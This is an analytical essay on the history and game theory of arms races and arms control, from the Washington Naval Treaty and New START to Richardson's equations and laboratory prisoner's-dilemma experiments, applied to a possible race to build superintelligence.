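In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and other large warships. The first three accepted fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Any of them could have gained an advantage by building more while the others kept to the limits. But an open race would have strained Britain, which was deep in debt, and Japan could not have won it.

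Cheating was easy to see because large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so the treaty needed no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that "it would not be long before" it heard of a new battleship from one source or another. A state might have got away with a slightly heavier ship, but the Admiralty thought this would make little difference.

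The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so spies alone could not have checked compliance. Inspectors could have checked it, as they had in Germany after the First World War. Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and its security depended on keeping that secret. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn of its defences in the Philippines.

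Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but monitoring may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit. If the inspections needed to detect cheating reveal too much about those weaknesses, no agreement is possible.

Their model also implies that if monitoring can be made good enough without revealing anything else of military value, two states can always reach a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. If each state sees every breach immediately, cheating starts the same race that the two would have had without a deal, with the same odds, so neither has lost anything by trying restraint first. This is encouraging for an agreement on superintelligence, where the temptation to cheat could be enormous. But the model treats arming as a burden that both sides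 would like to avoid. A state that wants AI for its civilian benefits would also have to give those up under a deal, and perfect monitoring would not make up for that loss.

Iraq shows what can happen when a state has stopped its weapons programmes but cannot safely prove it. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear what inspectors would pass on to the Americans. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

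The naval limits suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though the powers kept arming in other ways. The limits collapsed when the Japanese admirals who opposed them prevailed and Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. Inspectors cannot prevent an open withdrawal, since there is no hidden violation to find. Japan's rivals had time to react, because the *Yamato*, the first battleship Japan completed after leaving, entered service only in December 1941, five years after the limits expired. A state that left an agreement on superintelligence might need much less time.

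### Missile treaties and their collapse

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two sites each against missiles, and two years later they reduced this to one. A country that alone had a working defence could have attacked without much fear of retaliation. If both had tried to build one, each would have added missiles to get through the other's defence, and neither would have been safer. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration was pursuing an American advantage as well as stability and disarmament when it signed.

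Satellites made the missile agreements of 1972 possible. Coe and Vaynman report that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once each side could count the other's silos from space. Mobile missiles were harder to count because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States therefore proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections as part of a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret technology and industrial processes.

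The two sides found a way round the problem after 1985. American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing anything about the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were opposing inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had recently come to power. This fits the argument of a 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

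The world's nuclear powers now have about 12,000 warheads, less than a fifth of the peak, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. This shows that states can reverse an arms build-up, but most of the reduction came after the Cold War ended, when there was less to compete over.

Most of the treaties are no longer in force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, five years after first publicly accusing Russia of violating it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Trachtenberg's think tank, criticizes Washington for usually being reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the repeated games, a state responds to a breach as soon as it sees one, but a real government may spend years deciding whether to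 admit that its treaty has failed, which adds to the detection lag.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for a time, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that the United States was not interested, because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. It is unclear whether any informal restraint replaced the treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant reports that the two countries do not have even an unofficial understanding.

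The Kremlin said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In October President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported. Russia wants any deal to take account of British and French weapons. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and no longer publishes its size. The arrangement now depends on at least five states, after half a century in which two could manage it between themselves.

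The end of formal limits on nuclear arsenals need not lead to a rapid buildup. According to War on the Rocks, the United States will not be able to make 80 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) a year until the 2030s, whereas it could make thousands a year during the Cold War. It could, however, put stored warheads back on existing missiles sooner.

### States that did without the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections and received help with civilian nuclear power. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) records how far each country went towards acquiring nuclear weapons. The last row of the table comes from Our World in Data.

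| Stage reached | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Explored the possibility of a weapons programme | 31 |
| Launched a programme | 17 |
| Acquired weapons they could deliver | 10 |
| Have them today | 9 |

(A second summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17.) South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* does not count the three countries as former nuclear powers because they never had operational control of those weapons.

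This record is much better than experts expected. After India's test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and incentive to follow, according to an essay republished by the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. Nuclear weapons spread to only ten countries in about 60 years, though dozens more could have afforded them. This fits poorly with Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026), which lists "inevitable proliferation" among the recurring features of technology and says that technologies often spread quickly and widely.

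For many of those countries, the bomb may not have been worth having. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Others had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. In stag hunt terms, this protection raised S, the payoff for restraining alone, so those states could hold back without trusting their neighbours.

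Cheating was also risky. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that civilian nuclear programmes make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful, even though they teach a country much of what it needs to build a bomb. But detection is not enough to stop a determined government. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, though it was much poorer than most of the countries that abstained.

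The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that leading states can persuade others to stay out of a race. It is much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves will stop, since none of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes has given up its weapons. South Africa did give up its weapons, but the Cold War was ending, the threats on its borders were receding and its white government was preparing to negotiate away its own power. No great power in a similar position has given up a weapon it thought it needed.

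### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and little reason to develop a cheaper means of mass killing that weaker countries could copy.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to oversee it as one of three governments that held the official copies. It then secretly enlarged its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A scientist who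 defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

The Soviet leaders broke a ban that the United States was keeping, which means they saw more to gain from racing alone than from mutual restraint. They may not have known they were alone, since Soviet officials reportedly assumed the Americans were cheating too. In that case, inspections might have removed one of their reasons to continue. We can therefore infer little from the convention about how an agreement with inspections would fare, but it is strong evidence against relying on signed promises alone.

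Despite its size, the Soviet programme did not change the balance of power. The United States could ignore its suspicions for years because nuclear deterrence still worked. A secret superintelligence project might not leave its rivals that much time to respond.

### Valuable technologies that nobody rushed to build

Weapons treaties are a small part of the evidence for restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people routinely hold back from technologies without any treaty. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

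AI Impacts has investigated three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

| Technology | What it might have been worth | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
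| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Public opposition, bans and costly safety rules |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | Vaccines more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives | Medical ethics and review boards |

Regulators in these cases expected blame if they approved something harmful and little credit if they approved something useful, so they tended to refuse. A small group of scientists could also make a subject disreputable. When the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold within two years. Limits on use also slowed development. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but around 1970 regulation and protests reduced construction, which gave companies fewer chances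 to learn from building them.

AI Impacts' own main reason for doubt is that nobody knows who would have captured the value. A vaccine company, for example, would not have earned much of what society gained from an earlier vaccine. This objection is weaker for geoengineering. If the estimates are right, a large country that received 5% of a $1 trillion benefit would gain $50 billion after spending at most $10 billion. But it would lose nothing if another country paid instead, so it would have no reason to hurry. Likewise, Italy did not become less secure by banning nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors.

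Human genetic engineering comes closer to a contest between states. Grace notes that it could make countries more competitive, and that they barely pursue it even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, and a rival could start later without falling far behind.

The evidence is also thin. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more cases, including nuclear and chemical weapons, but describes them as plausible and not yet investigated. Grace herself wonders whether some weapons "just aren't useful". Slow progress may not be restraint either. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although no one was trying to prevent it.

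These cases refute the claim that people will build anything valuable as soon as they can. They are a better guide to industrial robots than to superintelligence, because a country that refused robots would feel the disadvantage gradually.

### Which cases get remembered

Counting famous races and famous treaties overstates how often states race, because a decision not to build something may leave only a memo, which is easier to overlook than the ships, missiles and memoirs a race leaves behind. Suppose that states were tempted to race over 50 technologies, raced over ten and abstained from 40. If historians wrote about every race but only one abstention in ten, readers would find ten races and four abstentions and conclude that states race about 70% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.

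Lists of cases of restraint have the opposite bias. Grace and AI Impacts looked for restraint, which is easy to find among technologies that few governments wanted. It is also hard to tell how useful an abandoned technology would have been. Before 1939, many physicists doubted that nuclear energy would ever have a practical use. If everyone had dropped the subject then, a later list of tempting technologies that people had resisted might have left it out as worthless.

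Treaties are a biased sample too, since governments mostly sign limits they can check and expect to keep. The governments that complied well with the Washington limits on battleships might not have complied with limits on aircraft. Finally, no historical record can include a race that killed everyone, so the absence of such a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

None of these biases can be measured, and they skew the count in different directions, so counting cases cannot show how likely a race to superintelligence is. The similarities between particular cases are more useful.

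### How far the cases resemble superintelligence

| Case | Similar to superintelligence | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race | The leader wants to freeze its lead and the follower refuses | A country could come second at sea and remain secure |
| Atomic bomb | Rivals know little of each other's progress and hope for a decisive weapon | The project began during a world war |
| Missile build-up | Each side may greatly overestimate the other | Extra missiles soon added little |
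| Washington Naval Treaty | The largest facilities are expensive and hard to hide | Anyone could see what a battleship was for |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few suppliers control essential equipment | The leading states kept their own weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Civilian work can conceal a breach | The breach brought no decisive advantage |
| Nuclear power | Large civilian benefits compete with public fear | Countries that abstained were no less secure |

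The most common difficulty in these cases is telling civilian use from military use, which ruined the attempts to limit air forces in the 1920s and 1930s. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe it as a dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. AI is an extreme example, because a data centre can look the same from outside whatever it is computing. Data centres also contain commercial and military secrets, so inspections would raise the problem Britain faced when it wanted to hide its empty stores.

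The historical cases cannot show how a state would behave if it believed that losing would be permanent. In every race described here, the losing side could still catch up, find allies or compete in some other way. Even the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years.

No state has had to negotiate over a weapon that might escape its owner's control and destroy both sides without a war. The failure of a single system could be enough, and AI Impacts warns that if so, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. The nearest precedent is the fear, which Arthur Compton discussed, that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated that this was practically impossible and went ahead with the test, so nobody knows what their government would have done if they had found a 10% chance of it.

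## Statistical studies of arms races

Statistical studies test whether one state's arming predicts another's. They cover many countries and years, so they rely less on a few famous cases. Much of this work traces back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

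Richardson's model has two countries, whose levels of arms are x and y. The levels change over time at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and more slowly the more it already has (−ax), because arms are expensive. It also has a standing grievance, g, which does not depend on either country's arms and is negative if the country feels goodwill. The second country's l, b and h work in the same way. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as mutual fear, and a and b as "internal brakes". As an example of a country reacting to its rivals' arms, Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites Britain's aim before the First World War of having a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

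Neither level changes when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

Whether the countries settle there depends on how strongly they react. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first keeps arming until its extra costs balance the extra threat, which takes k/a units. The second responds to each of those with l/b units of its own, or kl/(ab) in all. The balance is stable only when ab > kl, because kl/(ab) is then less than 1 and each response is smaller than the one before. If kl/(ab) is more than 1, the responses keep growing.

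Calculus gives the same condition. Let u and v be the two countries' distances from the balance, so that du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. If both distances change at the same constant proportional rate λ, then (λ + a)u = kv and (λ + b)v = lu, and multiplying these equations gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl. The distances shrink if the larger solution for λ is negative, which is true exactly when ab is greater than kl.

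Suppose two identical countries each start with 20 units of arms and a grievance of 10. In the stable example, k and l are 0.3 and a and b are 0.5, so kl is 0.09 and ab is 0.25. The runaway example swaps these values, so kl is 0.25 and ab is 0.09.

| Year | Arms of each country, stable example | Arms of each country, runaway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 39 | 140 |
| 10 | 46 | 467 |
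| 20 | 49 | 3,772 |

The stable pair approaches 50 units each. The runaway pair has no limit, although in practice money would run out or a war would start.

One country could stop the runaway race without its rival's agreement by reacting less. If the second country cut l from 0.5 to 0.1, the two would settle at 200 and 100 units, though the second would have to accept having half as many arms as its rival.

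Goodwill can also change the outcome. If both grievances in the runaway example were −10 instead of 10, there would be an unstable balance at 50 units each. Two countries that started at 60 would race, reaching 77 within five years, while two that started at 40 would disarm to 23. As in a stag hunt, the same countries could end up either racing or disarming.

Adding a third country can turn a stable balance into a race. With the coefficients that were stable for two countries, each of three countries would react to its two rivals with a combined strength of 0.6. That exceeds the brake of 0.5, so all three would arm without limit. Smith notes that this can happen even when every pair would be stable by itself.

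### Reaction is not choice

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations contain no payoffs, and neither country looks ahead. Governments in a runaway race of this kind might therefore stop if they saw where it led, whereas governments in a prisoner's dilemma race even though they foresee the outcome.

But the two approaches are connected. If racing were a dominant strategy in the two-choice games, a state would race whether or not its rival did, so it would not react to its rival and k would be zero. k is positive in a stag hunt, where each state wants to do what the other does, and negative in chicken, where each wants to do the opposite. Lichbach (1990) formalizes the connection in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* by using the preferences in Richardson-type models to work out the outcomes of all four games.

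If a state reacts strongly to a rival's arms, that is some evidence against the claim that states race whatever their rivals do. It is not conclusive, because a state using grim trigger in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also reacts to its rival, and a state that would race in any case may still adjust how much it spends.

Finding no reaction is just as hard to interpret, because the states might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or following domestic routines. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advises analysts who see conflict to consider deadlock before asking why states missed a chance to cooperate. He writes that if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred racing to arms control, conflict between them was inevitable.

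### What military budgets show

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it would in a runaway race, and he took this as support. But Smith points out that spending may grow this way even if countries aren't reacting to each other. Suppose two countries each raise their budgets by 8% a year because their own arms industries demand it. Both budgets double in nine years, although neither government is responding to the other. Two countries arming against a third could produce the same pattern.

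Later researchers tried to estimate k and l directly by testing whether a rival's arms help to predict a country's spending after allowing for its spending the year before. Last year's spending is usually a very strong predictor. This suggests that budgets have a lot of inertia, though two countries in a long, steady rivalry would also have steady budgets. It is also unclear what the estimates of a and b measure. Smith says they could reflect economic exhaustion, the speed at which a government moves towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia.

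The results also depend on choices that the theory does not settle, such as which exchange rate to use, how many years a reaction takes and what else to control for. A researcher who tried four measures of arms, three time lags, three periods and two sets of controls would have 72 versions of the test. Even if there were no reaction, on average three or four would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

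Most surveys of this research, including one by Smith and Paul Dunne in 2007, find limited evidence that rivals' spending or forces follow stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were a partial exception, as their military spending appeared to fit a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. Perhaps each worried less about the other's tanks once it had a nuclear deterrent. Or the pattern may never have been very solid, since 36 years of annual figures is a small sample.

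Statistical studies of the American-Soviet arms race could miss a real reaction. During the supposed missile gap, the United States was reacting to its own mistaken estimates of Soviet forces. An analyst with the true figures would have seen a country well ahead and still building, and might have concluded that it was not reacting to its rival.

Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Dieter Senghaas called it "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", citing research on how particular weapons came to be built. He thought arms races came from each country's own armaments policy, and Colin Gray argued much the same about the United States and the Soviet Union.

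Toby Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) argues that because arms races are costly, two well-informed governments should prefer to settle their dispute before a race starts. Rider therefore attributes races to uncertainty, with states revealing information by arming. He expects races to be most likely when rivals are uncertain and have something important at stake, and his statistical tests support this. A contest over superintelligence would meet both conditions. But if uncertainty causes races, better information might prevent some of them, whereas it would prevent none if racing were always the best choice.

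### How races end without war

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, examine how states can slow a race through unilateral action, tacit bargaining or negotiation. They assume that each side would rather race than restrain alone (P > S). This rules out chicken, which they consider an unrealistic model of a long race because a state in that game would back down if its rival kept arming. They add that some of the excluded games can still lead to arms races when states lack full information.

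Their examples are all races that did not lead to war. They cite a list that the political scientist Samuel Huntington drew up in 1958:

| Race | Years |
|---|---|
| Britain and France | 1840–1866 |
| France and Germany | 1874–1894 |
| Britain against France and Russia | 1884–1904 |
| Argentina and Chile | 1890–1902 |
| Britain and Germany | 1898–1912 |
| Britain and the United States | 1916–1930 |
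| Japan and the United States | 1916–1922 |
| United States and Soviet Union | from 1946 |

Three of the seven completed races ended with treaties limiting warships, which are easy to count. Argentina and Chile signed one in 1902, Japan and the United States in 1922, and Britain and the United States in 1930. The other four races ended without an arms treaty. Germany, for example, turned from its navy to its army, and Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in 1904 instead of limiting their fleets.

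The list leaves out Huntington's races that led to war, so it cannot be used to estimate how often races end peacefully. The seven completed races on it took between six and 26 years to end peacefully, with a median of 14. A race to superintelligence might be over before its participants had that much time to learn restraint.

A unilateral step works only if the rival understands it. Downs and colleagues quote Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, on the agreement in the 1830s to make Belgium neutral, which stopped its fortresses from serving as bases for attacking France. He wrote that France "ought" to see this as proof of the other powers' peaceful intentions, but the French had to decide for themselves whether to see it that way.

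Even a purely defensive step can lead a rival to buy more weapons. Suppose one state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons about 10% less effective. The rival now needs roughly 10% more weapons for each objective, which raises the cost of each objective by the same proportion. If it responds by pursuing 10% fewer objectives, it buys about as many weapons as before. If it gives up only 5%, it buys more, and if it gives up 15%, it buys fewer. Downs and colleagues conclude that defences could slow a race or speed it up, depending on how sensitive the rival is to cost.

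In tacit bargaining, each state adjusts how much it arms in response to the other, without a formal agreement. The faster the two can see and respond to each other's moves, the more chances they have to reward restraint. But a rival may bluff, intelligence may be poor, a friendly gesture may look like a trick, and leaders may not control their own armed forces. Negotiation lets states explain their actions, though they can still lie.

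### Whether arms races lead to war

Other studies look at the effects of arms races. If a race makes war more likely, it lowers the payoff P, the value of racing together.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, smoothing out yearly fluctuations, and multiplied the two growth rates. A high product meant both sides had been arming rapidly.

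| Before the dispute | Disputes | Wars | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| No arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |

Critics attacked both the index and the choice of disputes. Multiplying growth rates can produce odd results, since two countries with rates of 20% and 5% get the same score as two with rates of 10%. Counting a world war as many separate conflicts between pairs of countries is also a problem. If 15 of the 23 escalations came from a single general war, for instance, counting that war once would leave nine escalations in 14 disputes. The share would still be high, at 64%, but would rest on much less evidence.

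Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's coding and index, and could not reproduce his result using major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample used measures of an arms race devised by Diehl and another critic, Michael Horn. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and escalation whichever measure or set of disputes she used. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her result is good evidence that Wallace's method did not create the link, although the link could be statistically significant and still much weaker than he reported.

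All three studies examine only disputes that have already started, so they cannot show whether arming prevents disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of states race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have ten disputes, five of which become wars, and the other pairs have 40 disputes, eight of which become wars. Racing looks dangerous because half of the racing pairs' disputes end in war, compared with a fifth of the others'. Yet the racing pairs have fewer wars, because arming has deterred most disputes.

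Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied "strategic rivals", states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that races deterred conflict.

Hostility might still explain both the arming and the wars, since a government that expects war has a reason to arm first. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate processes, but researchers continue to disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are merely a symptom of bad relations. Wars also often start without an arms race. Richardson found that historians mentioned one before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

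Even if races do cause wars, the studies do not show how many governments saw the danger and raced anyway.

### From military budgets to a technology race

These studies found only weak evidence that states react to their rivals' arms increases, which counts against the claim that a state must answer every one. They are less useful for predicting a race to superintelligence, in which a state might believe its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, because in most of the years they cover, nobody believed that.

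Most of the studies measure military spending, and few separate out research. Spending is an input, as Smith notes, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. Defence spending could be an especially poor measure of capability in AI, where a better algorithm may be worth more than a larger budget. Private companies also do much of the spending on AI, so a regression on defence budgets could fail to detect a race at all. Annual figures on AI investment since 2015 would not solve the problem, because they would provide only about ten observations per country from which to estimate a reaction, a brake and a grievance.

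Richardson's model also has no finish line. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's objection that the word "race" is misleading, because athletes know where a race starts and ends and arming states do not. Developers of superintelligence may have a finish line without knowing where it is. A government could not estimate from experience what the next advance in AI would add, as a navy could with one more battleship.

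Industrial robots fit the equations better because they accumulate over time and their numbers can be compared across countries. But a regression would have to separate reactions to a rival from ordinary business investment, which also increases the number of robots.

Smith also describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails when military technology has increasing returns, so each addition is worth more than the last. The leading state then becomes more dominant in its chosen technology, and weaker opponents have reason to switch to something else, such as terrorism. There may also be several equilibria, so arms control could move states from a high level of arms to a lasting low one. AI that helps to build better AI might have increasing returns, but the military budgets in these studies mostly paid for weapons without them.

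## Experiments, simulations and surveys of decision-makers

Military budgets show what governments did, but not what they wanted or what they expected of their rivals. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the payoffs themselves and watching what people choose. Other researchers have asked politicians which outcomes they prefer, or had people play presidents and company heads in a simulated AI race.

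### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

In the usual experiment, two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether they play another. If the chance of another round is 75%, a match lasts four rounds on average, but neither player knows which round will be the last. Each player then starts a new match, usually with a different partner.

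In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from 15 studies of one-shot and repeated games, in which 2,415 players made 157,170 choices between cooperating (restraint) and defecting (racing). They used the data to estimate how many players would open a match with restraint in a mild prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs equivalent to T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1.

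| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In experiments with repeated games, experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of meeting again, but beginners hardly do. This weakens the hope that repeated play would restrain a race to superintelligence, because governments would have no chance to practise first. They do have some experience of other arms agreements, and advisers who know the theory.

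An earlier experiment by the same economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that restraint fades to low levels with experience if it is not an equilibrium. The pooled data show the same thing. They also show that restraint is far from universal when it is an equilibrium:

| Players who open with restraint | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
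| Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual restraint is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Restraint is also risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Players cannot be sure what their partners will do. Suppose a player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 6, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0) has a 75% chance of another round after each one, and is choosing between grim trigger and racing throughout. If the partner uses grim trigger, the player earns an average of 16 over the match by using it too and 12 by racing. With a partner who always races, the averages are 6 for grim trigger and 8 for racing. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the player thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the partner will use it.

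Now suppose S is −14, so that restraining alone even once is disastrous. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, because S doesn't affect what a player gains by cheating a restrained partner. But a player now has to be 80% sure that the partner will show restraint before doing the same. When 20 people played an equivalent game, at most one opened the seventh match with restraint. In another experiment, with less temptation to cheat and little to lose by restraining alone, 86% did.

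A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy if it alone shows restraint is in something like the game with S = −14. Playing repeatedly could then make restraint possible without making it likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people show restraint only when it would be a good choice even if they had serious doubts about their partners.

Players also learn from their previous partners. A player whose last partner opened with restraint is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next match with restraint, even though the next partner is usually a different person. Two groups that start with similar expectations can therefore diverge, one towards restraint and the other towards racing.

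The theory predicts behavior well when players know when the game will end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared matches that ended at random with fixed-length matches of the same average length. Players showed more restraint when they did not know which round would be last. In fixed-length games, restraint typically collapses near the end, as backward induction predicts, though it often survives the early rounds.

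Kindness explains little of this restraint. In games where mutual restraint is an equilibrium, players who give away more money in other experiments are no more likely to show restraint, and most players in one study said their main aim was to earn "the most points in the long run". This makes the results somewhat more relevant to states, since states can keep a bargain without liking each other.

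### Mistakes and communication

Some experiments add the false alarms and involuntary defections that could end a bargain between states. In one by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight, and both players saw only the choices that resulted. Two players who both used grim trigger would have had a 23% chance of starting a permanent race by accident in the first round.

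Most players avoided this trap. They waited for a second or third violation before retaliating, or retaliated for a while and then returned to restraint. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that strategies of this kind fitted about 74% of the players, compared with 47% when the computer did not alter choices. Restraint remained about as common as in similar games without errors. States could be this patient only with breaches that did limited damage.

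Restraint is harder to maintain when the two sides see different evidence. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave each player a private report of the partner's last choice. When the reports were 90% accurate, 78% of players chose restraint in the first round. When they were 60% accurate, little better than chance, 44% did, about as many as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in a game played only once.

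Explaining errors afterwards may also help. In a small experiment by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder, a computer sometimes cut both players' payoffs, so that each might suspect the other of cheating. Players who later learned which cuts the computer had made showed restraint in 68% of their choices, compared with 21% among players who never learned. Only 16 people took part, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the result suggests that an inspectorate would help by clearing states of false suspicion as well as by catching cheats.

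Experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues and by John Van Huyck and colleagues found that people playing stag hunts often settle on the worse equilibrium. But when Cooper and colleagues let both players announce their plans before choosing, most pairs reached the better outcome, although nothing bound them to keep their word. A promise to cooperate is more believable in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects to be believed has no reason to break it.

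### What politicians said they wanted

In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Plous questioned whether the superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that each side preferred mutual restraint but believed the other wanted an advantage.

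Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) defines it as a situation in which both sides like mutual arms reductions best, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and each thinks the other would most like to arm alone. Plous accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that a perceptual dilemma fitted the more recent evidence better. That evidence included a new survey in which members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted.

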